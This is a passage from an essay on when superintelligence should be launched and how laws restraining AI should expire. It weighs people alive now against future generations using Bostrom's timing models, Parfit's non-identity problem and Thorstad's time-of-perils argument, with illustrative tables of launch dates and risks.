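The law against perpetual control has always been easy to enforce because the dead cannot enforce their own wishes, and a court can simply refuse to carry out the void part of a will. An AGI that enforced a constitution would not die, and there might be no court with power over it. The modern practice of waiting to see what happens would be dangerous with such a system, because by the time the arrangement had lasted too long, nobody could end it. The older test is safer because it judges an arrangement at the outset by what could happen. Before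 release, a steward should ask whether the system could give anyone permanent control, and should treat even a fairly small chance of this as a serious objection.

### Should restraints on AI expire?

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless someone renews them. He thinks this is especially suitable for questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AI systems should have or who should own resources in space. His precedent is Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms were temporary. He calls this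 an early idea that needs more research.

A law could also expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a certain number of years, since AI might bring decades of change in a few years. Suppose a law expired once the world's total computation since its passage reached 20 times the first year's amount. If use doubled every year, the law would expire during its fifth year. But a company that disliked the law could make it expire sooner by using more computers.

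Letting a law expire automatically is risky when the danger it guards against remains. Jefferson preferred expiry to repeal because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a bad law in force after most people have turned against it. Madison pointed out that the same obstacles can stop a legislature from renewing a good one. If a law against releasing untested AI lapsed in 2046 because two parties were quarrelling about taxes, a company could legally release a dangerous system the next day. The legislature could pass the law again a month later, but it might not be able to recall the system.

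The default should therefore depend on which mistake later people could correct. Emergency powers over AI and a government's exclusive control of an AGI project should lapse automatically, because a legislature can grant them again if it still needs them, while rulers who keep them may use them to stay in power. A ban on systems that might cause extinction or permanent dictatorship should stay in force until someone decides to lift it.

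Jefferson's worry about laws that outlive their reasons remains, and it is serious for a ban that causes deaths by delaying cures. Established companies might defend the ban to keep out competitors, and officials might do so to keep their jobs. Regular reviews would help if an independent body had to publish the current evidence of danger and the legislature then had to vote on the ban. A simple majority should be enough to lift it, so that the generation that imposed the ban has no more say than the one that lives under it.

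Lawmakers could also have a ban end when a particular event occurs, such as a system passing specified safety tests. But a ban that lasts "until AI is safe" has much the same fault as the gift to the first of Anna's children to become a doctor, because nobody can be certain that the matter will be settled within a reasonable time. The law should define the tests precisely and set a date for reconsidering them if no system has passed.

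## Can interests still be balanced when one side could lose everything?

A trustee who pays a widow slightly too much at her grandchildren's expense can usually make up for it later. No one could make up for an existential catastrophe, which would take everything from later people and, in the case of extinction, prevent them from existing. A steward can still weigh present benefits against later people's safety, because its choices only make catastrophe more or less likely. But the right balance depends heavily on how much it matters that later people exist at all.

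### Bostrom's earlier case for safety

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive now, but he also made the best-known argument for the other side. In *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), he estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, a civilisation that settled them all would have a population of 10^23. Every second of delay in settling them would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives, or about 10^29 if computers could run human minds.

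Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years and our decisions can delay their settlement only by years or decades. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of what they could support. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

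This argument hardly depends on the exact numbers, but it assumes that later lives will be good, that they count fully despite coming later, and that the world is better with more good lives in it. Many people reject the last assumption. Bostrom recognised in the same paper that someone who cares only about existing people must instead weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out that trade-off. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view there too, but according to the paper's online version, that work "might never get done".

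### The timing rule with the long future counted

A rough version of the missing calculation is fairly easy to do, because Bostrom's timing rule also works for humanity as a whole. Let h be the yearly risk that something other than AI causes extinction, and let k be the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of a launch. Suppose that a successful launch ends all other extinction risk and a failed one kills everyone. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

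P* = h/(h + k)

Until then, a year of safety research does more for humanity's chances than the other dangers do to harm them.

If h is 0.1 per cent, the figure Stern used, and the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the steward should launch when the risk reaches about 0.9 per cent, which takes nearly 38 years. When only people alive now counted, the best plan was to launch after nine years, at a risk of 19 per cent. The table compares several launch dates, using Bostrom's death rates for people alive now.

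| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity survives | Living people expected to reach the longer life | Average life expectancy of the living |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 81% | 64% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 6% | 92% | 57% | 810 years |
| 30 years | 2% | 95.0% | 46% | 670 years |
| 37.7 years | 0.9% | 95.4% | 39% | 560 years |

These survival figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and Bostrom did not publish them. They depend most on the size of the other dangers (h). If h were 1 per cent, the steward should launch after 17 years, at a risk of almost 9 per cent. If h were 0.01 per cent, the wait would be 59 years. The calculation also assumes that the other dangers stay constant and that the launch date does not affect how good the long future is.

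In the model, delaying AI for up to nine years raises both the average life expectancy of people alive now and humanity's chance of survival, because people alive now would also die in an AI catastrophe. Delay beyond 38 years harms both present and future people. Their interests conflict between years nine and 38, and the conflict gets worse over time. Waiting until year 20 instead of year nine raises humanity's chance of survival by 11 percentage points but lowers the life expectancy of people alive now by about a tenth. Waiting from year 30 to year 38 adds only 0.4 points, and about 660 million of the people alive today die during those eight years.

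These are averages, so they don't show that a person with five years to live would want a launch today. Unlike future generations, she and everyone else alive now already exist, and some philosophers think this difference is decisive in weighing their interests.

### Do people who never exist have a complaint?

If humanity dies out before 2200, nobody will be alive then to object. Under what Parfit calls the No Complainants Claim, an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs somebody who exists at some time. An AI launch that caused extinction would wrong the people it killed, but not the people who were never born because of it.

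A similar puzzle, which Parfit named the non-identity problem, arises even if humanity survives. Who is born depends on exactly when conception happens, and launching superintelligence would change so many lives that an entirely different set of people would eventually be alive. Suppose that a hasty release leaves the people of 2200 poor and powerless, but with lives still worth living. Those people would never have existed if the steward had waited, so the hasty release was not worse for any of them.

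Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, illustrates the non-identity problem with a woman called Clare. If she conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that causes death at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait, although conceiving now would not be worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist.

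In an article he was still working on when he died in 2017, Parfit argued that causing someone to exist can benefit that person if the life is good. On his Wide Principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even when the two outcomes contain different people. Clare should therefore wait to have a child, because a child she had now would live 40 years and a different child she had later would live 80. Extinction would also be in one way worse, because it would give later people no benefits.

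One of Parfit's examples closely resembles Bostrom's model. In it, we could all live for a thousand years, but only in a way that left us unable to have children. If everyone chose this, human history would end when we died. Parfit thought the choice would be wrong, because it would benefit us much less than humanity's survival would benefit the many people who came later. He thought it similarly wrong to increase or ignore existential risks.

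The usual objection is that existing can't benefit anyone, since never existing would not have been worse for them. Parfit replied with the case of Sam, who would suffer for fifty years if he existed. That life would clearly be bad for Sam, even though there would be no Sam to be better off if he never existed. If existing can harm someone, it is hard to see why it could never benefit someone. I find that convincing, but it doesn't follow that creating a good life matters as much as saving one. Parfit also accepted that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them.

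He did object to a general rule that gives the benefit of existing less weight than other benefits, because the rule can go round in circles. Imagine three outcomes:

- Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80.
- Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60.
- Harry lives to 80 and Dick to 60.

The rule ranks the second outcome above the first for Tom's sake, the third above the second for Harry's, and the first above the third for Dick's. A steward largely avoids this cycle because people alive now exist whatever it decides, and hardly anyone born centuries from now would exist under more than one of its plans.

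Parfit also left some room for putting the living first. He found it fairly plausible that we should save a dying man of 70, even if he would gain only one more year, rather than ensure that a person not yet conceived will be someone who lives 20 years longer. This would be like saving our own child before several strangers. He thought saving the man would make the world go worse but might still be right. But he warned that if every generation favoured itself this way, together they might wreck the Earth.

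His argument is therefore a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction would matter only to its victims. It is less useful for setting a launch date, because nobody loses anything important by waiting in Clare's case, whereas patients may die if a steward waits.

Trust law also leaves open whether the non-existence of later people would be a loss, a moral question it has had no need to answer. Courts protect people who may be born into a class of beneficiaries, such as a testator's grandchildren. In *Swan*, the judge even assumed that a child would exist when this was very unlikely. But if no child is born, the money goes to whoever is next in line, and the trustee owes nothing to the child who might have been. The trustee also has no duty to encourage the family to have children.

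### Does a dangerous future count for less?

Even if all possible lives count, there may not be many of them. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think humanity is in great danger should put less value on reducing that danger, because the future they are protecting is probably short.

He begins with a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

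V = v × (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only four centuries. Halving the risk for this century alone raises that to only four and a half, because the full risk returns in the next. Removing the risk completely for this century would add just one century, however high the risk had been.

If humanity could expect 400 more years with a steady population of 8 billion, and people lived for 80 years, about 40 billion more people would be born. They would outnumber the living by five to one. That is a strong reason for caution, but much weaker than the one Bostrom's figure of ten trillion lives a second would give.

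The result changes if the danger will soon pass, an idea known as the time of perils. If the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. (Thorstad's text says 160, but his table and formula give 16.) The same cut is worth only 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that risk every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on safety, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time left.

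Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a safer future and finds none of them convincing: humanity might become wiser, richer societies might spend more on safety, or people might settle other planets. Settlers on Mars, for example, would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken control of the Earth. In a footnote, he sets aside the possibility that AI might end the dangerous period.

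That is a large omission when the decision is about AI. In the comments on *Summary*, Harris's (2023) short account of Thorstad's paper, a reader called Larks objected that AI was the main reason most people expected the danger to pass. Jeremy Gillen similarly argued that AI with the right aims should permanently reduce other risks. titotal replied to Gillen that an AI that permanently halved the risk from 20 to 10 per cent a century would raise the value of the future only from four centuries' worth to nine. Wei Dai asked what could still cause a 10 per cent risk in every century once civilisation had the technology to guard against all known threats.

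The pessimist's argument also requires near certainty that the risk will never fall close to zero, as *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent a century for ever, and a 10 per cent chance that it falls to 0.01 per cent after this century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 20 centuries, almost all of it from the less likely case. A steward who is unsure how long humanity will last should therefore give the long future considerable weight.

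Thorstad's argument doesn't favour an earlier launch for later people's sake either. If a successful launch only halved the other dangers in the timing example, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year, the best risk for humanity to launch at would fall to 0.5 per cent and the wait would rise to 44 years, because an AI that protects us less gives us less reason to hurry. His argument does reduce how much the long future outweighs the needs of the living, which may matter a great deal in the years when the two conflict.

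### Huge numbers and tiny probabilities

Haggstrom quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of "one millionth of one percentage point" at over a hundred million lives. This follows if at least 10^16 people might live in the future. Taken literally, this valuation would justify delaying a cure for ageing by a year for an undetectable gain in safety, even though 62 million people now die each year.

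Haggstrom wrote in his 2016 book that the idea of politicians following this reasoning made him extremely uneasy. He therefore objects both when Bostrom leaves future generations out and when Bostrom lets them outweigh everything else. These positions are consistent, since someone can care about later people without letting every tiny chance of helping them override the interests of the living. Philosophers call the worry about such tiny chances fanaticism.

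The last part of the 38-year wait is open to a serious objection. In the model, the final year would raise humanity's chance of survival by only about 0.005 percentage points, while about 80 million people alive today would die. Researchers could not estimate the risk of launching nearly that precisely, so the steward would be letting people die for an improvement that might not exist.

The objection is much weaker in the earlier years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, argues that concern for the distant future does not depend on tiny probabilities. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that humans survive for a billion years either very high or very low. In the timing example, waiting until year 20 gains 11 percentage points, which matters even without astronomical numbers.

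Some calculations support extreme caution even when they give the distant future almost no weight. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a planner who does this by discounting future welfare at 3 per cent a year. Even if AI raised economic growth to 30 per cent a year, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.0028 per cent, or about one in 36,000. As in Jones's model, the planner would accept far more risk if extra consumption lost its value more slowly as people grew richer, and probably also if AI greatly extended lives.

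### Four ways to count both sides

A steward who accepts that living and future people matter still needs a way to combine their claims. The four methods below use the same example, in which the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year.

The simplest method is to add up everyone's welfare. If each year of life counts equally and 40 billion later people would each live for 80 years, the best time to launch is after about 12 years. The delay rises to 20 years with 260 billion later people, 30 with 1.2 trillion, and nearly 38 with Bostrom's numbers. The method is attractive because nobody's life counts for less because of when they live. But the answer depends on a population that nobody can predict, and with a large enough population the steward would have to accept the final year's 80 million deaths. This method also counts creating a life as equal to saving one, which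 Parfit's argument did not establish.

The second method protects humanity's survival first and balances other interests only within that limit, much as a trustee need not endanger the capital to produce a larger income. In the strict form, the steward launches on the date that gives humanity the best chance of survival, again after about 38 years, and considers patients only where helping them adds no risk. In a milder form, the steward sets a minimum chance of survival, then chooses the date that meets it and is best for the living. With a minimum of 90 per cent, the steward would launch after 17 years.

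This milder form doesn't require guessing how many people will ever live, but somebody still has to choose the minimum, just as somebody has to set a yearly limit on risk. A one-in-ten chance of extinction is still frightening. The minimum might also be impossible to reach if other dangers were growing, and the steward would then have to choose the safest plan available.

The third method compares the strongest complaints that individuals could make. It draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who thinks an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. On this approach, small losses to a billion people do not together outweigh a terrible loss to one person.

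Suppose one woman can expect five more years of life without AI and another can expect sixty. An immediate launch would give each of them a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 13 years would lower the first woman's to about 100 years and raise the second's to about 1,000. The first woman would therefore lose 600 expected years if the steward waited, and the second would lose 300 if the steward launched now. If the steward's rule is to avoid the largest loss to either woman, the steward should launch today and accept a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone.

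We could instead compare what each woman would lose from the life she can already expect. A failed launch would take sixty years from the younger woman and five from the older, so the younger woman's complaint would be stronger and the steward should wait much longer. The method gives opposite answers because it doesn't specify what counts as a loss. It also protects later people poorly. On its narrow version, people who never exist have no complaint, and the non-identity problem weakens the complaints of those who do exist. Parfit notes that Scanlon did not think such claims covered the whole of morality.

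The fourth method gives each moral view a limited share of the decision, like seats in a parliament. Suppose half the seats go to the view that only the living count and half to the view that only humanity's survival counts. Every launch date between now and year 38 is scored under each view, from 0 for the worst date to 1 for the best. The date with the highest average score is about 14 years away. If the survival view gets three-quarters of the seats, that date is about 19 years away.

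The limit on each share is essential. If a steward instead multiplied the stakes under each view by the chance that the view was correct, even a 1 per cent chance would make 10^16 future lives count as 100 trillion, and the living would hardly matter. But there is no obvious way to decide how many seats each view deserves, and a steward could choose the numbers to get the date it already wanted.

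| Method | Launch after | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Add up welfare, with 260 billion later people | 20 years | 6% |
| Add up welfare, with an astronomical number | 38 years | 0.9% |
| Protect the capital, with a 90% chance of survival | 17 years | 8% |
| Strongest complaint, by expected years lost | 0 years | 50% |
| Equal shares for the two views | 14 years | 12% |

Members of the parliament can bargain over more than the date, an advantage the table leaves out. Those who represent the living might accept a longer wait for superintelligence in return for quick access to specialised medical AI and public money for clinical trials. Those who represent the long future would give up little by agreeing, as long as the medical systems were not dangerous themselves. This deal could be better for both sides than compromising on a wait between nine and 38 years.

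I would first set a minimum chance of survival, then bargain over what remains. The minimum protects later people without requiring anyone to count them. It should be as high as the steward can get without making patients wait for gains too small to measure. In the example, that suggests a launch closer to year 20 than to year 9 or year 38, though different assumptions would move all three dates.

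Faster safety research would also bring the two sides' preferred launch dates closer together. If the launch risk fell by a fifth each year instead of a tenth, the best date for people alive today would be in about seven years, and the best date for humanity's survival in about 21. The gap would shrink from 28 years to 14, and both launches would be safer than they would be with slower research.
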